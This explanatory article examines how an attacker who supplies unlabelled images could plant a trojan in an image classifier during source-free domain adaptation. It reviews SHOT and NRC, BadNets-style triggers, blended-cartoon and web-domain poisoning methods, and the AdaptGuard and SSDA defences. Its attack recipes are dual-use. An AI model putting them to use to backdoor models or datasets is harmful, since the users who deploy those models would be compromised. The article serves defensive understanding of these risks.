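# Protecting model adaptation from trojans hidden in unlabelled target-domain data

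## What is model adaptation, and what is a trojan?

Model adaptation tunes a trained classifier, the *source model*, to a new setting, the *target domain*. The user has a source model trained by someone else and unlabelled images from the target domain, but can't access the original training data. The adapted model sorts images into the same classes as before but makes fewer mistakes on those from the target domain. Much of the literature calls this source-free domain adaptation. A related practice, test-time adaptation, updates a model on the inputs it receives while in use.

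A *trojan*, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*, and then it gives an answer an attacker chose in advance.

A user who adapts a model on unlabelled images that someone else collected is trusting the collector, perhaps without having thought about it. A collector who has added a trigger to some of those images may be able to put a trojan into the user's model.

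### Why a trained model needs adapting

A classifier learns the regularities in its training images, including accidental ones. A network trained on catalogue pictures of staplers has seen them on white backgrounds in even light, and some of the cues it relies on are missing from a webcam picture of a messy desk. Researchers call this difference between the two kinds of pictures "domain shift", and it lowers accuracy, sometimes by a lot, even though the staplers are the same.

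Labelling a few thousand webcam pictures would fix much of this, but it takes work. An older family of methods avoids that work by training on the labelled source images and the unlabelled target images together to align the two sets. This requires the source images, which their owner may be unable or unwilling to share. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, gave privacy as one reason, with personal phones, surveillance cameras and hospitals as examples. Their other reason was file size. The source images of VisDA-C, a large benchmark, take up 7,884.8 MB, while a model trained on them takes up 172.6 MB. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior*, still cite privacy, add safety, and name autonomous driving and medical image analysis as fields where domain adaptation matters. Sharing the model instead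 of the images protects privacy only partly, since NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists attacks that recover information about training data from a model alone.

In *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) report results on clean data that give a sense of the gain from adaptation. They used Office, a benchmark with 31 classes of object in three domains: pictures from Amazon, DSLR photographs and webcam photographs. The network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They adapted it with two widely used methods, SHOT and NRC, on 80% of the target images, without labels, and tested it on the other 20%.

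| Source → target | Unadapted (%) | After SHOT (%) | After NRC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → Webcam | 77.4 | 92.5 | 93.7 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 62.0 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| DSLR → Webcam | 95.0 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 63.6 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| Average | 74.5 | 85.7 | 87.0 |

On average, SHOT removes a little over two fifths of the errors without any new labels. The gain is small between the two cameras, where the source model already made few errors, and large when Amazon's pictures are the source or the target.

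### SHOT: confident, varied predictions

SHOT (Source Hypothesis Transfer), the method Liang and colleagues proposed, splits the network into two parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, its *features* (256 of them in the object-recognition experiments). A small classifier head then turns the features into a probability for each of the $K$ classes. SHOT freezes the head and retrains only the extractor. The head is the only remaining record of where the features of each source class lay, so keeping it fixed means the extractor has to learn to map target images into the regions that the head already assigns to mugs, staplers and lamps.

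With no labels to match, the extractor needs some other goal. Liang and colleagues asked what the outputs would look like if the domain shift had gone away. Each prediction would be close to certain, and the predictions would differ from one image to another. Their *information-maximisation loss* has a term for each property:

$$L_{ent} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\log p_{ik}, \qquad L_{div} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

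Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$ for image $i$, and $\bar p_k$ is its average over all $n$ images. Training minimises $L_{ent} + L_{div}$. $L_{ent}$ is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, from zero when all the probability is on one class to $\log K$ when it is split equally among the $K$ classes. $L_{div}$ is minus the entropy of the *average* prediction, so lowering it pushes the average towards an even split over the classes.

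A toy case makes the trade-off visible. Suppose there are three images and three classes (mug, stapler, lamp), and use natural logarithms.

| Predictions for the three images | $L_{ent}$ | $L_{div}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant but varied: (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.950 | −1.099 | −0.148 |
| Confident but all alike: (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) three times | 0.394 | −0.394 | 0 |
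| Confident and varied: (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | 0.394 | −1.099 | −0.704 |

When every image gets the same prediction, the two terms cancel exactly, however confident that prediction is. Without $L_{div}$, confidently labelling every image a mug would minimise the loss. On Office-Home, a benchmark with 65 classes of everyday object in four visual styles, minimising entropy alone lowered the model's score from 60.2% before adaptation to 55.5%, while using both terms raised it to 70.5%.

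The diversity term assumes that the classes are about equally common in the target data, which may not be true of a real collection. A more serious problem is that nothing in the formula refers to the true classes. If the predictions in the last row are rotated, so that the mug is labelled a stapler, the stapler a lamp and the lamp a mug, the sum is still −0.704. Adaptation stays near the right answer because it starts from a source model that is already right about most images.

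### Pseudo-labels from class centroids

SHOT narrows this gap with *pseudo-labels*, which are classes that a model assigns to unlabelled images and that training then treats as labels. The simplest choice is the model's top class, but that repeats the model's mistakes. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from the second of five classes for which the model outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Training on the top class, the first, would drive the model towards complete confidence in a wrong answer.

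So SHOT goes by where the image's features lie:

1. For each class, it computes a *centroid*, an average of the features of all target images in which each image counts in proportion to the probability that the model gives it for that class.
2. It gives each image the class of the nearest centroid, measuring distance by the angle between the two lists of numbers (cosine distance).
3. It recomputes each centroid as the plain average of the images that now carry its label, and assigns the labels once more.

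The last step can be repeated, but Liang and colleagues found that running it once was enough. SHOT then updates the labels after each pass through the data.

An image's pseudo-label can differ from the class the model thinks most likely. Suppose there are only two classes, mug and stapler, and the features are two-dimensional vectors of equal length, so only their direction matters. Four images have features at 0°, 10°, 60° and 80°, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.05 of being a mug. The third image's top class is therefore mug. But the mug centroid is at about 18° and the stapler centroid is at about 68°, so the third image is about 42° from the mug centroid and 8° from the stapler centroid, and its pseudo-label is stapler.

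The full SHOT objective adds the usual classification loss on these labels, with a weight $\beta$ that Liang and colleagues set to 0.3 in most experiments:

$$L_{SHOT} = L_{ent} + L_{div} - \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i\hat y_i}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the pseudo-label of image $i$. On Office-Home this raised accuracy from 70.5% to 71.8%, whereas pseudo-labels from the model's own top class left it at 70.3%. On VisDA-C the two kinds of pseudo-label did equally well, at 82.9%. Most of SHOT's improvement over the unadapted model therefore comes from the information-maximisation loss, at least on these benchmarks, and the centroids are a useful correction.

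### NRC: agreement with the neighbours

The other method, Neighborhood Reciprocity Clustering (NRC), comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation*. It uses local structure instead of centroids. NRC builds on the observation that when an unadapted source model processes target images, their features have shifted relative to the boundaries between classes, but images of the same class still tend to cluster together. An image's neighbours are therefore a fair but imperfect guide to its class. In the Office-Home task from art to real-world pictures, about 75% of nearest neighbours had the correct label.

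NRC keeps a store of the features and the current prediction of every target image. For each image it looks up the few images with the most similar features (three, on Office-Home) and trains the model to agree with them:

$$L_{N} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k \in N(i)} A_{ik}\; s_k^{\top} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction for image $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, $s_k$ is the stored prediction for neighbour $k$, and $A_{ik}$ is a weight. The product $s_k^{\top}p_i$ multiplies the two predictions class by class and sums the results, so it is large when both give high probability to the same class. Suppose an image has the prediction (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and its neighbour has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The product is 0.38. It rises to 0.66 if the image's prediction matches its neighbour's, and to 0.80 if the image's prediction puts all its probability on the second class. Training therefore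 moves the image's prediction from its own top class towards its neighbour's and makes it more confident.

Some neighbours deserve more weight than others. Image B may be among image A's nearest neighbours without A being among B's. NRC gives full weight, 1, only to *reciprocal* neighbours, where each image is among the other's nearest, and 0.1 to the rest. It also includes the neighbours' own neighbours, again at 0.1. A further term ties each image to its own stored prediction, which limits the damage from bad neighbours, and a diversity term serves the same purpose as in SHOT.

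The weights given to neighbours affect accuracy considerably. On Office-Home, Yang and colleagues measured 59.5% accuracy for the unadapted model, 69.1% with equal weights on the nearest neighbours and 71.1% with the reciprocal weighting. Adding the neighbours of neighbours raised accuracy to 72.2% with the reciprocal weighting, but lowered it to 65.2% when every neighbour counted equally.

SHOT and NRC are no longer the most accurate methods. *COSMO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies on Office-Home of 71.9% for SHOT and 72.2% for NRC, against 86.4% or 88.4% for its own method, depending on the version of CLIP that assists it. CLIP is a large model trained on pairs of images and text, and one version reaches 79.1% on Office-Home with no adaptation at all, so much of the recent progress comes from CLIP. COSMO still uses older techniques, including training on pseudo-labels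 and a diversity term of the same form as SHOT's. SHOT and NRC remain the important methods here because Sheng and colleagues attacked them and tried to defend them.

### How an attacker plants a trojan with labels

Ordinary trojan attacks are designed for supervised training, where every training image has a label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed the basic method. The attacker picks a trigger and an *attacker's class*, the class that the network should assign to inputs containing the trigger. (Most papers call this the "target class", which is confusing next to "target domain".) The attacker then adds the trigger to copies of some training images, changes the copies' labels to the attacker's class, and puts these *poisoned images* into the training set. A network trained on the mixture learns the ordinary task from the clean images. It also learns from the poisoned images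 to assign inputs with the trigger to the attacker's class, because the trigger is the feature that reliably accompanies the changed label.

Gu and colleagues tried this first on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the trojan, and the trojan failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

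They then put a trojan in a network that classifies American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the trojan. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

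A trigger can cover the whole image instead of a small patch. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues blended a second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into each poisoned image. The poisoned image is $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$, where $x$ is the original image, $t$ is the trigger picture and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the trigger shows. With a random pattern as $t$, 115 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed more than 97% of the time, and accuracy on normal test images stayed about the same.

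Experiments on trojans need two numbers:

- *Clean accuracy* is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

An attacker and a defender both want high clean accuracy, but the attacker wants a high attack success rate and the defender wants a low one. A user who checks a model on ordinary validation images measures only clean accuracy, which a well-made trojan hardly changes.

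A trigger can cause some errors even in a model without a trojan, so an attack success rate somewhat above zero doesn't prove that a trojan is present. In another of the traffic-sign experiments, where the attacker wanted *any* wrong answer, adding the yellow square lowered the accuracy of the network without a trojan from 90.0% to 82.0%. The network with the trojan got only 1.3% of the triggered signs right. Its accuracy on clean signs was also lower, at 86.4%, which a careful user might have noticed.

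### Trojans and adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is also an altered input that produces a wrong answer, but it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a small change to a test image that alters the model's prediction. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own attack puts something new into the model. An adversarial example requires control of only the test image, while a trojan planted by poisoning also requires control of some training data, since the trigger has to appear in both. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both.

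A *universal adversarial perturbation* is one fixed pattern that changes a model's predictions on a large share of images, so it can look like a trojan's trigger. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptGuard*, computed such patterns from source models trained on clean data and found that they were still harmful after adaptation. A pattern is not a trojan's trigger if it would have worked just as well had all the training data been clean.

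### No label to change

The BadNets recipe relies mainly on the changed label, which trains the network to associate the trigger with the attacker's chosen class. In what NIST calls clean-label attacks, the attacker cannot change the labels, but the training images still have labels that somebody else supplied. The images in model adaptation have none. The user's own model generates any pseudo-labels during adaptation, and in the setting that Sheng and colleagues studied in 2024, the attacker has no access to the source model and does not know which adaptation method the user will run. The attacker can only alter images and supply them to the user, and it is far from obvious how altered images alone could link a trigger to one particular class.

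## Who could plant a trojan through the target data, and what must they control?

An adapted model depends on labelled source data, the source model trained on that data, and unlabelled target data. These may come from different suppliers, and an attacker could tamper with any of them.

| Entry point | Who the attacker is | What they can change | What they usually want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data | Someone who contributes to the source model's training set | Images and labels | Low accuracy in the target domain, or a trojan in the source model |
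| Source model | Whoever trains and distributes it | Training data, training procedure and parameters | A trojan that survives adaptation |
| Unlabelled target data | Whoever collects images for the user | Images only | A trojan that forms during adaptation |

### Poisoned source data

*Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) attacks the older methods that train on source and target images together. Its main attacks use no trigger and instead add wrongly labelled images to the source set to make the model do badly across the whole target domain.

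These methods look for features that keep two quantities small: the error on the source images, and the distance between the distributions of source and target features. Neither quantity involves the target labels. Mehra and colleagues proved that

$$E_T \ge \max(M_S, M_T) - E_S - D$$

Here $E_S$ and $E_T$ are the classifier's errors on the source and target domains, and $D$ is the distance between the two feature distributions. $M_S$ and $M_T$ measure how often the true class for a given set of features differs between the two domains, over the source and target images respectively. Training is set up to reduce only $E_S$ and $D$. If it brings both to zero but $M_T$ is 40%, the model still gets at least 40% of target images wrong.

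To produce such a disagreement on handwritten digits, Mehra and colleagues labelled target images as the next digit (a 1 as a 2, a 2 as a 3) and added them to the source set. On Office, they used the most similar wrong class as the label. They added one poisoned image for every ten images in the target set. The table gives target accuracy for DANN, which trains the features until a second network can't tell the two domains apart. MNIST and USPS are collections of handwritten digits.

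| Source → target | No poison (%) | Mislabelled source images added (%) | Mislabelled target images added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 92.2 | 93.4 | 1.0 |
| Amazon → DSLR | 84.1 | 79.1 | 59.8 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 64.7 | 44.3 | 17.6 |

Random guessing would get about 10% of the digits right, so an accuracy of 1% means the model learned to tell the target digits apart very well but gave them the attacker's labels. Mislabelled source images usually did much less harm, because correctly labelled ones outnumbered them. DSLR → Amazon is an exception because Amazon has roughly five times as many images as DSLR, so 10% of the target set is about half the size of the source set. Mehra and colleagues attribute the smaller losses on Office to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs.

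The poison can also look like ordinary source data. Blending a target image into a source image at 15% strength and giving the result a wrong label cut DANN's accuracy from 76.2% to 4.7% on one of the digit tasks.

In model adaptation, the user never trains on the source images, so poisoned source images can affect the adapted model only through the source model. Someone who contributes labelled images to the source set can use the BadNets method to plant a trojan, and whoever trains on those images may then unknowingly pass on a trojaned model.

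### Trojans in the source model

A dishonest model provider controls the source data, the labels and the training, so they don't need to hide the poisoning from anyone. Ahmed, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *SSDA*, trained trojaned models on the real-world photographs in Office-Home and then adapted them to its art images with SHOT, using only clean target data. Clean accuracy was about 74%. The attack success rate after adaptation was 99.6% for a BadNets patch, 98.1% for a blended picture and 99.9% for WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. But when the source was clip art and the target was real-world photographs, the success rate of the blended trigger was only 27.0%.

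One remedy is to throw away the source model's parameters and keep only its predictions. This is how AdaptGuard, the defence that Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, works:

1. The user takes a network with ImageNet training and gives it a new, random final layer.
2. The user trains this "student" to reproduce the source model's predictions on the target images, a technique called *distillation*. As training goes on, the user gradually averages the student's own predictions into the ones it has to match.
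3. The student also has to give the same predictions on adversarial versions of the target images. The permitted change grows from zero to 4 of the 255 brightness levels.
4. The user runs SHOT or NRC as usual, starting from the student.

The student learns only how the source model responds to the student's training images. If none of these images contains the trigger, the student is unlikely to learn the source model's response to it.

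Sheng and colleagues tested AdaptGuard against source models in which 10% of the training images were poisoned. They measured the share of triggered images that the adapted model still classified correctly. This is stricter than the attack success rate, which doesn't count triggered images misclassified into a class other than the attacker's target. With a blended trigger on Office-Home, AdaptGuard raised this share from 30.6% to 51.7% for SHOT and from 25.0% to 50.3% for NRC, while clean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 68.1% for SHOT and to 67.5% for NRC. The trigger therefore still lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points, though part of that may come from the blended picture making the object harder to see. In the one Office-Home task where they tested the parts separately, distillation alone raised accuracy on triggered images from 43.4% to 56.7% and the adversarial examples added only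 1.6 points, so most of the benefit against trojans seems to come from distilling into a fresh model.

SSDA, the defence that Ahmed and colleagues proposed, keeps the source model and tries to disable the parts that respond to the trigger. Each layer of an image network contains many *channels*, filters that respond to different patterns. Ahmed and colleagues write each channel's weights as a matrix $A$ and compute its spectral norm,

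$$\sigma(A) = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\lVert Ax \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

which is the largest factor by which the matrix can amplify an input. A trigger is often a small change to the image that has a large effect on the output, so a channel with an unusually high norm is suspect. SSDA sets a channel's weights to zero if its norm is more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer.

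This removes a lot of useful channels too. In the Office-Home task from art to clip art, a model compressed in this way reached a clean accuracy of only 10.8% after adaptation. SSDA therefore also adapts an uncompressed copy of the source model, and trains the compressed model on the copy's pseudo-labels. That restored clean accuracy to 56.5%, but the attack success rate was still 34.8%. Adding a penalty on high spectral norms during training brought it down to 4.3%. (The final figures match those for WaNet elsewhere in the paper, while the figures given for the undefended model match those for BadNets, so the steps may not all refer to the same attack.)

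Spectral norms are slow to compute at every step, so Ahmed and colleagues instead penalise the trace of $A^{\top}A$, which is the sum of the squared weights. This is in effect strong weight decay, a standard technique for keeping weights small. Their paper gives the trace as an upper bound on the spectral norm, which isn't true in general. For example, the 1×1 matrix $A = 0.5$ has a norm of 0.5, but the trace of $A^{\top}A$ is 0.25. The trace does bound the *square* of the norm, so the penalty still pushes high norms down.

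In the main Office-Home results, which cover three attacks on six tasks, SSDA brought the attack success rate below 5% in 17 of the 18 cases and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. The exception was WaNet from clip art to art, at 14.3%. SSDA was less effective on Office, where WaNet still succeeded 56.0% of the time from Amazon to DSLR and 55.4% from webcam to DSLR. SSDA can double the training time, since it trains two models.

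Neither defence addresses poisoned target data, an attack that starts from a clean source model. Both defences learn from the target images and assume that they are clean. If a supplier has put a trigger on the mugs, the clean source model correctly labels them as mugs and AdaptGuard's student learns to match those labels. SHOT or NRC then trains on the same images again. In SSDA, the uncompressed copy gives the triggered mugs the pseudo-label "mug", and the compressed model trains on that pairing. The spectral-norm penalty stays on throughout and might hinder a new trojan, but Ahmed and colleagues tested it only against trojans already in the source model.

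### Poisoned target data

An attacker who has no target labels might simply want adaptation to fail. *Label-Free Poisoning Attack Against Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) presents such an attack, which uses pseudo-labels in place of the true ones and optimises the poisoned data to mislead adaptation. Retraining tends to weaken the poison, so the attacker's objective includes a term to counteract this. A user with a modest set of labelled test images could notice the loss of accuracy, but the same test wouldn't reveal a trojan.

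Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Unlabeled Target Data?*, define an attacker who wants a trojan and has only the target data to work with:

- The attacker supplies the unlabelled target images and can alter any of them. In the hardest case they supply only the images of the attacker's class.
- The attacker knows the true class of each image, or can obtain the source model's predictions for it.
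- The attacker can't see the source model's parameters, and the source model is clean.
- The attacker doesn't know which adaptation method the user will run and has no influence over it.

This is the first of two versions of the study, which differ in the second item on the list. In the 2024 version, an attacker without true labels sends images to the source model, for example through an online interface, and uses its predictions to decide which images to poison. One of the two triggers also requires querying the source model, because the attacker computes it from a substitute model trained on the source model's predictions. The attacker can avoid contact with the source model only by having true labels and using the other trigger, a blended cartoon.

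That assumption fits a fairly narrow set of cases. If the source model is a public download, the attacker can read its parameters as well as its predictions. If it is private, a supplier of images may not know which model the user has. Relying on queries makes sense mainly when a provider gives the user the parameters but offers everyone else only an online interface.

In the version that Sheng and colleagues published in April 2025 at AAAI, an AI conference, the attacker uses true labels or predictions from CLIP, a public model. This condition is much easier to meet. The attacker needs to recognise only one class, such as mugs. A supplier who photographs mugs already knows what they are, and one with a large unsorted collection can use CLIP to pick them out.

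Other recent work on data poisoning varies in what the attacker knows and controls. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), the attacker also uses a public model to choose images and knows nothing about the victim's network, but can change the labels. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) concerns semi-supervised learning, in which the user has some labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Much like Sheng and colleagues' attacker, the attacker there knows the classification task and poisons only the unlabelled images, with no access to the labelled ones or the model. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) concerns a method that groups unlabelled images. Its attacker adds only a small share of the data but knows the victim model's architecture and training objective. By comparison, Sheng and colleagues' attacker knows much less about the victim but has much more control over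 the data, so whether the attack is a practical threat depends largely on whether anyone has that control.

### Could one supplier control enough of the data?

An attacker who controls the whole target set and selects images by their true labels adds the trigger only to the images of one class. If the classes are equally common, that is 3.2% of the images in Office, which has 31 classes, and 1.5% in Office-Home, which has 65. Controlling the whole set lets the attacker leave no clean images of that class in the target data. If the class is mugs, for example, every mug that the model trains on during adaptation carries the trigger.

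A single supplier is plausible when the data are specific to the user. A shop adapting a product classifier to its own cameras might well hire one firm to collect the pictures, and adaptation datasets tend to be small. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) makes a related point about active learning, in which people label the new images that a model selects. It argues that outsiders can reach new data more easily than the original training set, which often takes an insider to poison. The paper bases this argument on how such systems work and does not support it with measurements.

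Guidance that the NSA (2025) wrote with other US and Australian agencies lists the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as two of three significant areas of risk in AI data security.

Pictures scraped from the web are harder to control. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used set of captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on which of ten datasets they chose.

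Even 0.79% is only about half of one class's share of Office-Home. The comparison is rough, because a buyer can get a larger share of the mug class by favouring domains whose captions mention mugs. But the buyer can't remove the other addresses from the list, and the mug images at those addresses stay clean. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

One recommended defence is for publishers to issue a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture, so that users can detect any later change. The fingerprints wouldn't expose a supplier who adds the trigger before handing the pictures over, since they would still match.

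An attacker who supplies all the images of just one class may be less common in practice than one who supplies everything, even though the requirement seems weaker, because unlabelled pictures rarely come sorted by class. If one firm provides all the mug pictures and nothing else, a user who knows this effectively has labels for them. The attack is more believable when the user pools pictures from many manufacturers without keeping track of who sent what.

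The attacker, or an accomplice, must also be able to show triggered inputs to the finished model. Both triggers in the 2024 version cover the whole image. One is a Hello Kitty picture blended in at 20% strength, and the other changes each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. Anyone who can upload image files, such as a seller on an online marketplace, can add either trigger with software. Adding one is much harder when the user's own camera takes the picture, because the attacker would have to alter the whole scene.

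Small physical objects would be better triggers for a model that receives its images from a camera. Gu and colleagues used a Post-it note, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) mentions triggers shaped like eyeglass frames for face recognition. Sheng and colleagues chose triggers that cover the image because random image alterations during training can weaken or remove a small patch. They found existing attacks, including BadNets patches, ineffective on most adaptation tasks. On this evidence, the most plausible attacker is a sole supplier of target images who can also submit image files to the deployed model.

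## How can images without labels teach a model a trigger?

Model adaptation is given no labels, so it uses the model's own predictions instead. A clean source model classifies most target images correctly before adaptation begins. SHOT and NRC then train it to be more confident in its predictions and to give similar images similar predictions. Suppose every mug in the target data has a faint cartoon blended into it. The source model still classifies most of these pictures as mugs, so adaptation trains it to predict "mug" when a picture contains both a mug and the cartoon. The attacker can therefore pair the cartoon with the label "mug", as a BadNets attack requires, just by choosing which pictures to alter.

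The training doesn't distinguish the mug from the cartoon, so each update strengthens the model's response to anything in the picture that helps produce the answer "mug". The cartoon is easy to learn because it stays the same from one mug to the next, while handles, colours and camera angles vary. If the model links the cartoon to "mug" strongly enough, it also classifies a stapler with the cartoon on it as a mug.

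### A classifier with two features

A very small classifier shows why the choice of pictures matters so much. It has two classes, mug and stapler, and two features. The content feature $x_1$ measures how much the object looks like a mug, with positive values for mugs and negative values for staplers. The trigger feature $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The classifier computes a score and turns it into a probability that the object is a mug:

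$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A clean source model ignores the trigger, so let it start with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$.

Self-training takes the more probable class as the pseudo-label $\hat y$ (+1 for mug, −1 for stapler) and minimises the usual classification loss, $\log(1+e^{-\hat y z})$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on $n$ images changes the trigger weight by

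$$\Delta w_2 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i\,(1-c_i)\,x_{2,i}$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the pseudo-label. So an image with the trigger pushes the weight towards its own pseudo-label, and pushes harder the less confident the model is. An image without the trigger has no effect on the trigger weight.

| Image | Content $x_1$ | Probability of mug | Pseudo-label | Push on $w_2$ if the trigger is present |
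|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mug | 2 | 0.88 | Mug | +0.12 |
| Doubtful mug | 0.5 | 0.62 | Mug | +0.38 |
| Doubtful stapler | −0.5 | 0.38 | Stapler | −0.38 |
| Clear stapler | −2 | 0.12 | Stapler | −0.12 |

If only the two mugs carry the trigger, the pushes add up to +0.50. They stay positive throughout training, because a larger trigger weight only raises the classifier's confidence that a triggered mug is a mug. If all four images carry the trigger, the pushes add up to zero.

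If we hold the content weight at 1 and repeat the update with $\eta = 1$ and the trigger on the mugs only, the trigger weight passes 0.5 within five updates. That is enough for the model to classify the doubtful stapler as a mug when someone adds the trigger to it. The clear stapler requires a weight above 2, which takes about 40 updates because the updates get smaller as the model becomes more confident.

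In practice the content weight would also grow. If we let it grow in this example, the trigger weight never gets much above two fifths of the content weight, so the trigger can flip only staplers with a content value above about −0.4. The trojan can therefore be weak even if every gradient step moves the model in the direction the attacker wants.

The argument also holds for $K$ classes, with one trigger weight $v_k$ per class. Each triggered image changes $v_k$ in proportion to $[\hat y = k] - p_k$, where the bracket is 1 if $k$ is the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. If only mugs carry the trigger, the updates raise the mug weight and lower all the others. If the trigger is equally common in every class, the bracket averages to the share of images with pseudo-label $k$, and $p_k$ averages to the mean predicted probability of $k$. Both averages are near $1/K$ when the classes are balanced,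 so they largely cancel.

SHOT also minimises entropy, which doesn't use pseudo-labels but pushes the model the same way. For the two-class model, each image's entropy update to $w_2$ is proportional to $z\,p(1-p)\,x_2$, which is positive for images that the model classifies as mugs and negative for the rest. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) showed that in linear models, pseudo-labelling that refreshes the labels after every step goes through exactly the same sequence of models as minimising a standard approximation to entropy.

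### When every class carries the trigger

Spreading the trigger over all the classes can also weaken an existing link. Suppose the toy classifier has reached $w_2 = 0.2$ and all four images carry the trigger. The classifier is now a little more certain about the mugs than before, and they push the trigger weight up by 0.43 in total. It is less certain about the staplers, which push the weight down by 0.57, so the weight shrinks.

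This only works while the weight is small. At $w_2 = 0.7$, the trigger already makes the model classify the doubtful stapler as a mug, so its pseudo-label is wrong and it also pushes the weight up. The sum is then +0.53, and self-training strengthens the trojan even though every class carries the trigger.

Chen, Wei and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a linear classifier with a "signal" feature that determines the class and a "spurious" feature that is correlated with the class in the source data but independent of it in the target data. Self-training on the target data drives the weight on the spurious feature almost to zero if the classes are well separated and the source classifier is fairly accurate and doesn't rely too heavily on that feature. Simulations with neural networks on coloured digits and photographs of faces agreed with the theory. The researchers meant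 the result to encourage people to collect large, varied unlabelled datasets.

A poisoned dataset violates the assumption of independence because the attacker has paired the trigger with one class. Chen, Wei and colleagues state that self-training does not inherently favour the right feature. In one of their counterexamples, the classifier does not use the signal at all. Minimising entropy then *increases* the weight on the spurious feature, since a larger weight moves every prediction further from an even split.

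*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* uses the cancellation to defend semi-supervised learning. It blends unlabelled images with labelled ones from other classes, so that the trigger appears with many labels. This is a reasonable use of the idea but only weak evidence for it, because the paper's other two measures had already cut the attack success rate from 90% to 1%, and the blending served mainly to recover lost accuracy on clean images.

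### Evidence from semi-supervised learning

Better evidence comes from attacks that failed. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) tried to plant trojans through the unlabelled images used in semi-supervised learning. One of the methods they attacked, FixMatch, makes a lightly altered copy and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the model is confident about the light copy, its prediction becomes the pseudo-label for the heavy copy. These random alterations (crops, flips, colour changes, blanked-out squares) are called *augmentation*.

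An earlier attack, DeHiB, takes images from many classes, adds a perturbation meant to make the model assign them all to the attacker's class, and then adds the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 100 poisoned images among 50,000. It succeeded about 1% of the time against five semi-supervised methods. Augmentation disrupted the perturbations, so the poisoned images received pseudo-labels from several classes and the model could not link the trigger to a single class. Even when the attacker could see the user's labelled images, which is a strong assumption, the success rate was at most 35.8%.

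They concluded that the poisoned images should already belong to the attacker's class, so that the model assigns them to it because of their actual content. Their own attack used a faint grid as the trigger on such images and poisoned 0.2% of the training data, or 0.1% in one case. It succeeded more than 80% of the time in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and method, and about half the time in the other four. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

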